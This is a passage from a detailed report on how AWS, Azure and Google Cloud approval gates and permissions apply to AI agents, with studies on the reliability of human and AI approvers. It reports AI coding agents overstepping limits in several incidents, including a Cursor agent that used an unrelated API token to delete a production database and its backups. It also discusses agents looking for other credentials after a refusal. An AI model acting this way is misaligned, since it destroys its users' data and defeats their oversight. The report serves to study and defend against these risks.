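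AWS counts votes regardless of who casts them, so an administrator cannot require one vote from each department. The choice of team members can have nearly the same effect. For example, if three of five approvers must agree, and the five are two database engineers, two security staff and one manager from another office, no department can approve a request alone. Google Cloud's two-level approval, which is in preview, can require approval from a database engineer at the first level and a security specialist at the second, but either of them can then block the request alone.

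## What happens when an AI agent makes the request?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal, such as reducing a storage bill. The three platforms apply the same IAM checks and approval gates to an agent's calls as to a person's. The outcome depends largely on whose identity the agent uses.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can have its own identity, share a service account with other programs, or use the credentials of the person who started it.

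| Identity | What the agent may do | Whose name the approver sees | What the audit log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own agent identity | Whatever an administrator has given that agent | The agent's | The agent, and on Google Cloud also the user it acts for |
| A service account | Whatever the account may do, often for several programs | The account's | The account, but not necessarily which program used it |
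| Its user's credentials | Everything the user may do | The user's | The user, unless the platform marks the call as an agent's |

Agents cause the most trouble when they use a person's credentials. AWS warns that developers often let coding assistants use their own administrator credentials. Those permissions are broad because a person was expected to use them with judgement. An agent with the same permissions can misread an instruction and delete production data. An approver who sees the developer's name on a request may also assume that the developer has thought about it, when the developer may not know it exists.

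A separate identity removes that confusion, but it doesn't always involve a second person. An engineer who is an approver on Google Cloud can approve a request from an agent they started, because the two are different principals and the ban on self-approval doesn't apply. This is a reasonable check on the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against the engineer.

### How the platforms identify an agent's calls

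Agents often reach cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. An MCP server gives the agent tools, such as one that lists storage buckets, and turns each use of a tool into a call to the cloud. The cloud providers run MCP servers themselves, and Google Cloud has more than 50. According to AWS, one tool on the AWS MCP Server can call over 15,000 AWS interfaces.

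**Google Cloud** gives each agent on its supported services its own principal. The *Agent Identity overview* says that programs do not share an agent identity by default, that no other principal can impersonate it, and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. An administrator grants roles to the agent directly. The identity belongs to one deployment, so if a team deletes an agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent is a new principal without the old one's roles. An entitlement that named the old agent as a requester would presumably need an update too.

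An agent that uses one of Google's MCP servers needs both the `mcp.tools.call` permission and the ordinary permission for the underlying resource, according to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*. An administrator can deny the use of every tool that Google has not marked as read-only. This rule applies only to `mcp.tools.call`, so it does not stop an agent with a deletion permission from deleting resources by calling the service directly.

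Google Cloud's *Audit logging* explains that MCP calls appear in the logs under the service's name followed by `/mcp`, which makes them easy to filter. A company has to turn on the Data Access logs for MCP to get these records.

**Microsoft** has a comparable system called Entra Agent ID. According to Microsoft, each agent identity has either a service principal or a user account behind it, and an administrator can give it Azure roles on particular resources. Microsoft blocks agents from the most powerful directory roles, including Global Administrator. That restriction concerns the directory of users and programs, so it would not by itself keep an agent from holding the Backup Contributor role on a vault.

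An agent can sign in on its own authority, on behalf of a user, or through a user account created for it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out a weakness in how Microsoft stores the credentials. Each agent has its own permissions, but the credentials belong to a "blueprint", a template from which a company creates many agents. Someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as any agent made from it. If one of those agents has a role on a Resource Guard, the thief may gain that role too.

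**AWS** uses ordinary IAM roles for its agents and marks their calls. When a call comes through an MCP server that AWS runs, the server adds two keys that IAM policies can check: `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which is set to true, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, which names the server. A company can use these keys to let a developer delete files but block the developer's agent from deleting them through the server.

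In AWS's sample log entry for such a call, the identity is a developer's role and the `invokedBy` field contains `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, so an investigator can tell that the call came through the MCP server. CloudTrail classifies these calls as data events, which it records only if a company opts in.

Whether a request carries the mark depends on how it reaches AWS. Coding assistants can usually run commands on the developer's machine. If an assistant uses the AWS command-line tool there, the call goes straight to AWS without either key and looks like the developer's own work in the log. A company that runs its own MCP server can tag the agent's sessions for the same purpose, but the server sets those tags itself, so they are only as trustworthy as its code.

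The AWS MCP Server used to have its own permissions, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, and some companies denied them to keep agents out. Denying those permissions no longer has any effect, so these companies need to check their old policies and rewrite them with the new keys.

Identifying an agent in a log is easier than identifying it to an approver. AWS's approval portal shows the requester's principal, account and comment, but AWS doesn't list the MCP mark among these details. If an agent uses a developer's role to request a root certificate import, the comment may be the approvers' only clue that the request came from an agent.

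### One task on three clouds

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent finds several hundred old backups, concludes that nobody needs them and tries to delete them. AWS describes a similar error, in which an agent analysing storage costs mistakes production data in regular use for unused data and deletes it. Assume the agent has its own identity and the company has set up its platform's approval gate for backups, if there is one.

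**On Azure**, the agent has the Backup Contributor role on the vault, and the vault is linked to a Resource Guard with its default settings. Azure refuses the deletion because the agent lacks the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard. Azure doesn't notify anyone of the refusal, so the agent, or a person reading its output, has to ask the guard's owner for the role. Once the agent has the role, it can retry the deletion. If nobody acts, the backups remain.

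**On Google Cloud**, the agent's everyday role lets it read information about backups but not delete them, so its first attempt to delete the old backups fails with a permission error. An administrator has listed the agent as a requester in an entitlement that offers a role with the missing permission, and the agent requests that role for one hour. The service returns the state `APPROVAL_AWAITED`. If an approver agrees, the agent can delete the old backups until the hour ends.

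Google Cloud calls this arrangement self-elevation and recommends it for agents and service accounts as an alternative to permanent roles. If the entitlement doesn't require approval, the agent receives the role as soon as it requests it, and the only restraints are the time limit and the log entry.

**On AWS**, the deletion doesn't require a vote, so AWS carries it out immediately if the agent's IAM role and the vault's retention rules allow it. A company can use a policy to block the deletion when the request comes through AWS's MCP servers. AWS's sample policy only blocks deleting files and buckets in its storage service, so the company would have to add the corresponding AWS Backup operation.

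AWS also suggests that companies require approval for an agent's write operations. But an IAM policy can only allow or deny a call, not hold it for a vote, so another system would have to handle the approval.

For this task, it is better on any of the clouds to give the agent read-only access. AWS notes that many analysis and reporting tasks need nothing more. The agent can list old backups with their sizes and ages, and a person can check the list and delete the backups. The company still gets most of the benefit, since finding the backups is probably the slow part.

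AWS requires approval when an agent requests an operation on the published list. In the documented example, importing a root certificate, AWS accepts the call and returns an approval status of `PENDING`. The agent's software therefore has to handle quite different replies.

| | First reply | Who is notified | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, root certificate import | The request is pending | The approval team, by email | AWS runs the import |
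| Azure, backup deletion | An error about permissions on the guard | Nobody | The agent repeats the deletion |
| Google Cloud, backup deletion | A permission error, then "approval awaited" once the agent requests a grant | The approvers, by email | The agent repeats the deletion |

### Agents and PIM

In the Azure example, a person would request the Backup MUA Operator role through PIM, but an agent with a service principal can't. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* says that administrators cannot make applications, service principals or managed identities (identities that Azure maintains for programs) eligible for a role, because none of these can perform the steps that activate it. Those steps may include multifactor authentication, which assumes a person is present.

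The same page does not mention agent identities. An agent identity has either a service principal or a user account, so the ban appears to cover agents with a service principal. It is less clear whether the ban covers agents with a user account, and a company should test this case before relying on it.

The alternative is a direct assignment, which takes effect without activation, so the only approval is the decision of the person who assigns the role. If PIM offers an end date for the agent's assignment, that person should set one. Otherwise, they have to remember to remove the assignment.

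Microsoft has a separate request system for directory access, in which an agent can request a package of permissions for itself. Microsoft's *Agent ID governance overview* lists group memberships, directory roles and permissions for applications among the things a package can contain. It does not list Azure roles such as Backup MUA Operator, although an agent might be able to get such a role by joining a group that holds it.

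If the agent works with its user's credentials instead, the user can activate the role in PIM and the agent can use it. This is convenient but risky. Suppose an engineer activates the role to remove one obsolete backup while an agent is using the engineer's credentials to clean up storage. Until the role expires, the guard also allows the agent's deletions, although the approver knew only about the engineer's task.

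For an occasional deletion, it is simpler to have a person activate the role and delete the backups on the agent's list, so that the agent never needs access to the guard.

### What the agent's software has to do

The program that calls the language model has to manage the request, because the model's session may end long before an approver reads the email.

The agent must treat a "pending" request as unfinished, even though AWS's first reply to a certificate import looks much like a success. It should report the task as waiting and hold back any step that depends on it. On Google Cloud, it should wait until the grant is `ACTIVE`.

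**Duplicate requests** are a common risk in programs that retry whenever a reply is slow or missing. Google Cloud lets the caller attach a unique ID to a grant request, and ignores the request if it has completed another with the same ID in the past 60 minutes. The program can therefore safely resend a request after a network failure if it reuses the ID. After 60 minutes, Google Cloud still blocks a repeat if the first grant is open, because it doesn't allow two open grants with the same scope.

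AWS's certificate import example includes no such ID, and each new request opens a new approval session. A program that retried every ten minutes for a day could create 144 sessions and send 720 emails to a team of five. To prevent this, the program should store the identifiers from the first reply and check that request's status before sending another.

An administrator can also limit what an agent may request. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Multi-party approval* lists a condition, `mpa:RequestedOperation`, that restricts permission to open an approval session to particular operations. A company could let an agent request certificate imports but not the removal of the approval team. There is no good reason to let an agent request the team's removal, even though the team would probably reject it.

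**The reason for a request** should include facts the approver can check. "Storage optimisation" is of little use. A better reason might read, "Cost review, ticket 4821, requested by Priya Nair. Delete 37 backups of web-03, a server retired in March. No restores in 12 months." This invented example fits within AWS's 200-character limit, and an approver can verify several of its details without asking the agent. It also names the person responsible, which is especially helpful when the requester's identity is a service account. On Azure, the same text can go in the message to the guard's owner.

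The program may then have to wait up to 24 hours. In AWS's sample code for agents, temporary credentials last one hour, so the program will need new ones to check the result of a longer vote. It should save the request's identifier and deadline, along with the original instructions, outside the model's conversation. Otherwise, an agent that restarts during the wait may have no record of the request.

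The requesting role must also still exist when the team approves the operation, because AWS checks permissions a second time. If a company deletes an agent's role as soon as the agent stops running, an operation the team approves later will fail.

Google Cloud emails requesters about the outcome only if they are Cloud Identity users. An agent instead has to check the grant's state periodically or receive changes through Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service. When it makes the request, it can add the email address of the person who set the task, so that they hear about a refusal.

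Circumstances can change while the agent waits for approval. A server that looked retired may be back in use, or a colleague may have started restoring from one of the backups. On Azure and Google Cloud, approval allows the agent to delete the backups but does not delete them, so the agent can inspect each one again first and leave out any that no longer fit the description it gave. It should not add backups that have since become old enough to match, because the approver was never told about them.

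AWS runs a request automatically as soon as it is approved, so the program has to check for changes during the vote and alert a person who can stop the request.

**A refusal** should end the attempt. This takes care to program because similar errors can call for different responses. Azure's first error means that nobody has considered the request yet, so the agent should ask the guard's owner. On Google Cloud, `DENIED` means that an approver has considered the request and refused it. An agent that treats both as technical faults may look for another tool or set of credentials that works. After a refusal, the program should stop, report the approver's reason if there is one, and leave any new request to the person who set the task.

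An expired request is harder to interpret than a refusal, since the approvers may have been asleep. If AWS's reply doesn't show whether the approvers refused the request or it expired, a program that can't look up the session should assume a refusal. Even when the request has clearly expired, asking the user is usually better than automatically sending it again.

### An hour at machine speed

On Azure and Google Cloud, the approver in the backup example allows access for a period. An hour of access is often modest for a person. An engineer who checks each backup and deletes one a minute can delete 60 in that time, while an agent that makes one call every two seconds can make 1,800 calls.

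| Approved period | Where such a period can occur | Calls at one every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The shortest maximum in a Google Cloud entitlement | 900 |
| 1 hour | The example above | 1,800 |
| 8 hours | Microsoft's sample PIM request | 14,400 |
| 24 hours | The longest activation in PIM | 43,200 |
| 7 days | The longest maximum in a Google Cloud entitlement | 302,400 |

The rate is a cautious assumption. AWS says an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, although a provider's rate limits may slow it down. Some calls will read information rather than delete it. Still, if the agent has misunderstood which backups are old, and a colleague notices after five minutes, it may already have made 150 calls. Revoking the role then takes more time to take effect.

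A shorter access period helps, but the number of resources the role covers usually matters more. If an entitlement's conditions limit the role to the backups of one retired server, the agent can make 1,800 calls without deleting anything else. An approver who can't limit the role that narrowly should consider the most damage the agent could do in an hour, because the approval permits that too.

Voting on each operation would avoid this problem, but if AWS required two approvals for each of 1,800 deletions, the team would have to cast 3,600 votes, each with its own emailed code. A vote on one fixed list of backups would be more practical, but the platform would have to make sure that the agent deleted only those backups. None of the three services offers this kind of approval for backup deletion.

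### A prompt in the agent's own program

Many coding assistants ask their user to confirm a command before running it. The prompt can look like a cloud approval request, but it gives weaker protection because the agent's own program enforces it. The cloud receives the call only after this step and has no record of whether anyone saw the prompt.

| Control | Enforced by | Brings in a second person? | Applies if the agent calls the cloud directly? |
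|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | The agent's program | Usually not | Only if the program shows the prompt for that command |
| Rule against deletion through a provider's MCP server | The cloud | No | No |
| No deletion permission on the agent's role | The cloud | No | Yes |
| AWS vote, Azure guard or Google Cloud grant with approval | The cloud | Yes, if different people hold the two jobs | Yes, for whatever the gate covers |

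The person who answers an agent's approval prompt is normally the one who started the agent, so the prompt adds a human check but not a second person. In many programs, that person can also approve a whole class of commands in advance or turn the prompts off. If someone steals the credentials and uses them in another program, no prompt appears.

Prompts can appear in seconds, show the exact command and cover any action the program takes, including the many destructive AWS operations that have no vote. A developer who reads "delete 412 backups" may well spot the mistake before the program sends the call. A company that uses agents should probably keep prompts on and also remove permissions the agents don't need. AWS makes the same point about its MCP rules. If the underlying role cannot delete a file, the agent cannot delete it by any route that uses that role.

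Google Cloud has announced a cloud-enforced control for agents. Around the time of the company's 2026 Next conference, Hemrajani wrote in *What's new in IAM* that its Unified Access Policy was "coming soon" for agent identities. Administrators could write rules for an agent's access to particular tools and resources, and those rules could require a person's approval for sensitive actions. That would bring Google Cloud closer to AWS's approval of individual operations, since a person would approve the agent's action instead of an hour of access.

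## How reliable is the judgement behind an approval?

All of these services depend on an approver who can tell a bad request from a good one. Most of the recent evidence on how well people do this comes from AI coding agents, which ask their users to confirm commands many times a day. That evidence needs some adjustment before it applies to a formal cloud request that may arrive twice a year.

### What an approver sees

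| | AWS Multi-party approval | Azure, through PIM | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | IAM principal and account | The person | The principal |
| What they want | The name of one operation, and its Region | A role and its scope | Roles and the resource they apply to |
| When | Time of the request | Start and end of the access | Time of the request and length of the access |
| Why | A comment | A reason, if given | A justification, if given |
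| What the operation would do to the data | No listed field | No listed field | No listed field |
| What the requester did beforehand | No listed field | No listed field | No listed field |

AWS calls its list of details "non-exhaustive". The session record that programs can read can also hold a description and metadata, with up to 200 characters per metadata value, but AWS doesn't explain the metadata beyond saying that it is for the session. The PIM column is partly inferred from Microsoft's description of requests to extend a directory role, where the approver sees the requester's reason, the type of assignment and its start and end times.

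A request for a role that can delete backups doesn't show the approver how many backups there are, when anyone last restored from one, or whether another copy exists. Approvers with access to the resource can look these things up, but none of the three services requires them to.

The approver's explanation can be just as uninformative. In the Google Cloud sample where Alex lets Cruz administer storage for 45 minutes, Alex's reason is "Access allowed under existing policy". In a companion sample, Alex refuses an identical request eight minutes after that approval, giving the reason "Access denied under existing policy". These are placeholders, but a real approver could write either one, and an auditor couldn't tell from them why the decisions differed.

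The requester's earlier steps can change what a request means. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by text in a supplier's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Similarly, an agent in the cloud could delete the second copy of a database and then request access to delete its old backups. The request would look as routine as if the second copy still existed.

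### Does more information help?

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, each of whom used one of four displays to make 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. Half the actions broke the user's original instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
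| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The benefit of stating the effect is less certain. After adjustment, the last two displays differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

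A cloud approval request is closest to the first two rows. It includes the operation or role, but not the instructions the requester was working from or a log of what the requester has done. The easiest improvement is probably for the requester to state the request's effect in the comment or justification, and for the approver to refuse requests that leave it out.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was correct. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said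 that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar result for 36 people overseeing coding agents, who ran tests and inspected the output but not in a way that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. An approver's sense of having checked a request is therefore weak evidence that the check was effective.

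### How often people approve

The AI company Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default used to ask before running many commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The same users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

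Anthropic also reports an experiment that measures the errors directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

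Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it had a commercial reason to make manual review look unreliable. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own data at risk. People guarding their employer's backups would probably do better than 13.6%, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports involving agents and files, and also finds problems with user review, which contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on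 research with software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

The habit is older than AI agents. In a 2010 field experiment that Hossain and colleagues cite, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate.

### From frequent prompts to rare approvals

Unlike a Claude Code user, a cloud approver didn't start the task, so they have no personal interest in seeing it finish. They also have up to 24 hours to respond, and their name goes into an audit record. An approver for a backup vault may see no real requests for years, so we can learn little about them from the fall from 17% to 5% over a long session. That fall would become relevant if a company let its agents request access many times a day.

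Tiredness may explain why the testers got worse, but the 17% is harder to dismiss because it comes from early in the session, before much fatigue could set in.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee closer reading either. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on all 18 approved those seven 40.3% of the time. For another group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. This group approved the excessive actions 46.1% of the time. Some of these actions were harmless or even useful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake.

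Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were bad, but a company might see one bad request in a hundred. If reviewers with the best display kept the same error rates, then out of 1,000 requests they would refuse about eight of the ten bad ones and about 140 of the 990 good ones. Coworkers would soon complain about the refusals, and approvers would learn to say yes.

Approvers of rare requests also get little practice or feedback. AWS doesn't email them the result of a vote, and its test approvals show whether they respond but not whether they judge well. A company could include a deliberately flawed request in its recovery drills and see who refuses it. On AWS, the request should be for something harmless, because the operation runs if enough approvers approve it.

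### Two reviewers

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad requests. If they judge independently and both must approve, 4% of bad requests get through (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second reviewer always follows the first, the second review catches nothing more and 20% get through.

Most pairs will fall between full independence and one reviewer always following the other. If the second reviewer follows the first in a share *c* of cases and judges independently in the rest, the probability that both miss a bad request is 0.2 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2). This is 4% if the second reviewer never follows and 20% if they always do. A reviewer who follows half the time makes it 12%, which loses half of the possible benefit.

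Reliability also depends on the voting rule. On AWS, a request passes once it has enough approvals, whatever the other approvers think. The next table assumes that each approver votes independently, approves 20% of bad requests and refuses 10% of good ones.

| Approvals needed | Bad request passes | Good request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
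| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 20 | 93% | Almost 0% |

A team of 20 with a threshold of two would approve nearly every bad request, because only two of the approvers need to be careless. The same setting also does badly against stolen accounts, so there is little reason to use it. In Google Cloud, one denial ends the request. If an entitlement requires two approvals at a single level, the first two people to respond decide, and a bad request passes 4% of the time however many people are on the list. In Microsoft's PIM, the first approver to respond decides alone, so the 20% row applies.

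Approvers can more easily judge a request independently when they decide at the same time. AWS emails the whole team at once. In Google Cloud's two-level workflow, the second-level approvers know that a colleague has already approved the request, and they can read the grant's history tab before they decide. A company that uses two levels should have each level check something different. For example, the first could confirm that the work is necessary and the second that the role is no broader than it needs to be.

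Reviewers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because some requests are hard for everyone to judge. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so both missed 110. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100.

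The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, so they rarely caught what the check missed. Adding the check to the human reviewer would have cut the number of missed commands from 910 to 110, while adding the human to the check would have cut it only from 116 to 110.

### AI as the approver

The ticket check that Google Cloud suggests for automated approvers needs no AI, because an ordinary program can confirm that a ticket is open and names the requester. A language model is useful for the next step, judging whether the access fits the task. For example, it could flag a request from Cruz for control of all the storage in a project when the task is to rename one file.

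The most obvious advantage of an automated check is speed, since a program can answer at 3 a.m., and it also doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

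An AI approver may be consistent mainly on easy requests, which would weaken consistency as an argument for using one. Yan had a model classify 20 software tools by their consequences, ten times each. The model gave the ten clear tools the same labels every time, but it gave five of the ten difficult ones different action labels from one run to the next.

**Shared errors** are a serious problem when one agent approves another's request. If the two agents use similar models, both may misread a misleading name such as "old-prod-copy", and the second review then adds almost nothing. A company can choose a different model for the approver, but giving it different evidence probably helps more. For example, the approver could look up the date of the last restore instead of relying on the name.

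But the evidence has to be complete. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where an agent's files came from. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps with full records, but only 64% when some were missing. An AI approver in the cloud would likewise need the relevant audit logs, several of which are off by default.

**Misleading text in the request** is another risk, because the requester writes the justification. An agent can write a fluent but mistaken explanation without intending to deceive. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's messages from its automated check, which reads only what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. The check performed worse on a test set of overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the output of its tools.

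A cloud approver can hardly ignore the justification, which is often the only explanation it has. But it can verify the justification's claims, and fetch the ticket from the ticketing system instead of trusting a summary. It should also check who opened the ticket, since an agent that can open tickets could otherwise supply its own evidence. The same text can mislead people, so this objection also applies to careless human approval.

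A model can recognise that an action is dangerous and still wrongly conclude that the user agreed to it. This happened in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which did not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. On any cloud, a ticket that says "tidy up storage" could be misread in the same way.

Responsibility is harder to settle with better engineering. The log can show which agent approved a request, but the agent cannot answer to an auditor or a customer. A company can name an owner who is accountable for the agent's decisions, though that person may never have seen the request. Microsoft avoids the issue in PIM by not letting service principals approve requests. The rule also covers temporary group membership, according to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*.

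Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, a major use of cloud approval gates. This supports having an AI approver at the first of two levels and a person at the second. The person may simply defer to the agent's approval, so it would be better for them to decide before reading the agent's reasons, if possible.

AWS has started to promote an alternative to individual approvals. At its 2026 re:Invent conference, chief executive Matt Garman said that many companies still approve their agents' actions one by one and that this makes the agents less useful, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. A new service, Greenlight, derives rules from a company's processes, security policies and past agent behaviour, and enforces them outside the agent. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*,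 AWS engineer Marc Brooker calls this keeping people "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

Writing rules in advance gives people time to think, but they may still put off most decisions. Yan let a third group of participants write their own rules for what the assistant could do. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, the highest rate of the three groups.

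## Would these services have stopped recent deletions by AI agents?

Between December 2025 and April 2026, AI coding agents played a part in three widely reported deletions of live systems, one of them inside AWS. These cases can't show how often such deletions happen, because nobody knows how many agents ran with similar permissions and deleted nothing, and a deletion that an approver stopped would rarely make the news. But the accounts describe what the agents could access and what safeguards were in place, which is enough to work out which controls would have applied.

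### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a story the Financial Times broke in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make some changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use went down for 13 hours. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

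Amazon replied the next day that the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer (the tool customers use to examine their AWS spending) in one of its 39 Regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted an environment.

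Amazon and its employees also disagree about a second outage, which the employees said involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder also quotes the company as saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something failed in an internal system.

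The two accounts differ less on approval than they seem to. In both, an engineer had more power than they should have had, and Amazon doesn't claim that anyone else had to agree to the change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder argues that adding such safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with the explanation of user error. That seems a little unfair, since a two-person rule is meant to catch human mistakes too.

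A separate dispute in March concerned Amazon's shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that the rule existed and said AWS had no part in those incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The peer review at AWS is better supported than the sign-off rule because Amazon announced it itself.

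### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club offers online courses in data engineering. Its course platform ran on AWS and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes losing the platform while adding another website to the same infrastructure. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing the infrastructure would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

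Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, which records the resources it manages in a state file. On the evening of February 26, that file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

1. He told Claude Code to identify the duplicates and delete only those.
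2. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it.
3. The agent unpacked the folder. The old state file, which listed the live course platform, replaced the current one.
4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates individually.
5. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

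By about 11 p.m. the database, its automated snapshots, the network and the load balancers were gone. He doesn't say which AWS identity the agent used, but that identity could evidently delete the whole platform, so it was presumably his own or one just as powerful. The command ran with Terraform's automatic approval, which skips the usual confirmation prompt, and he was the only person watching.

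AWS Support found a snapshot that he could not see in his console. He upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev says the incident was his own fault. He has turned on deletion protection, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and has a program restore a copy of the database every night to check that the backups work. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reads each plan and runs it himself.

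### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, says that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an API token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with one call. The volume held the production database and its backups.

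The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane published his post on Saturday, April 25, and wrote that the deletion had taken place "yesterday afternoon". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, incorrectly implies that it happened on Saturday.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had the widest scope available and concedes that the creation process didn't make the choice of scope obvious. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, so Crane's complaint that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all goes too far. But these limits, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there,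 so a project token made for domains might still have been able to delete that project's volumes.

The platform did not require anyone to approve the call. The agent's written instructions against destructive commands were only text in its prompt. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. At least one other customer had already run into this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells someone whose volume disappeared on April 13 that the API offers no grace period.

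PocketOS restored the most recent backup Crane could find, which was three months old, and he spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says this took two days, while Crane says Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. The two figures are compatible because they start from different moments. Railway says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

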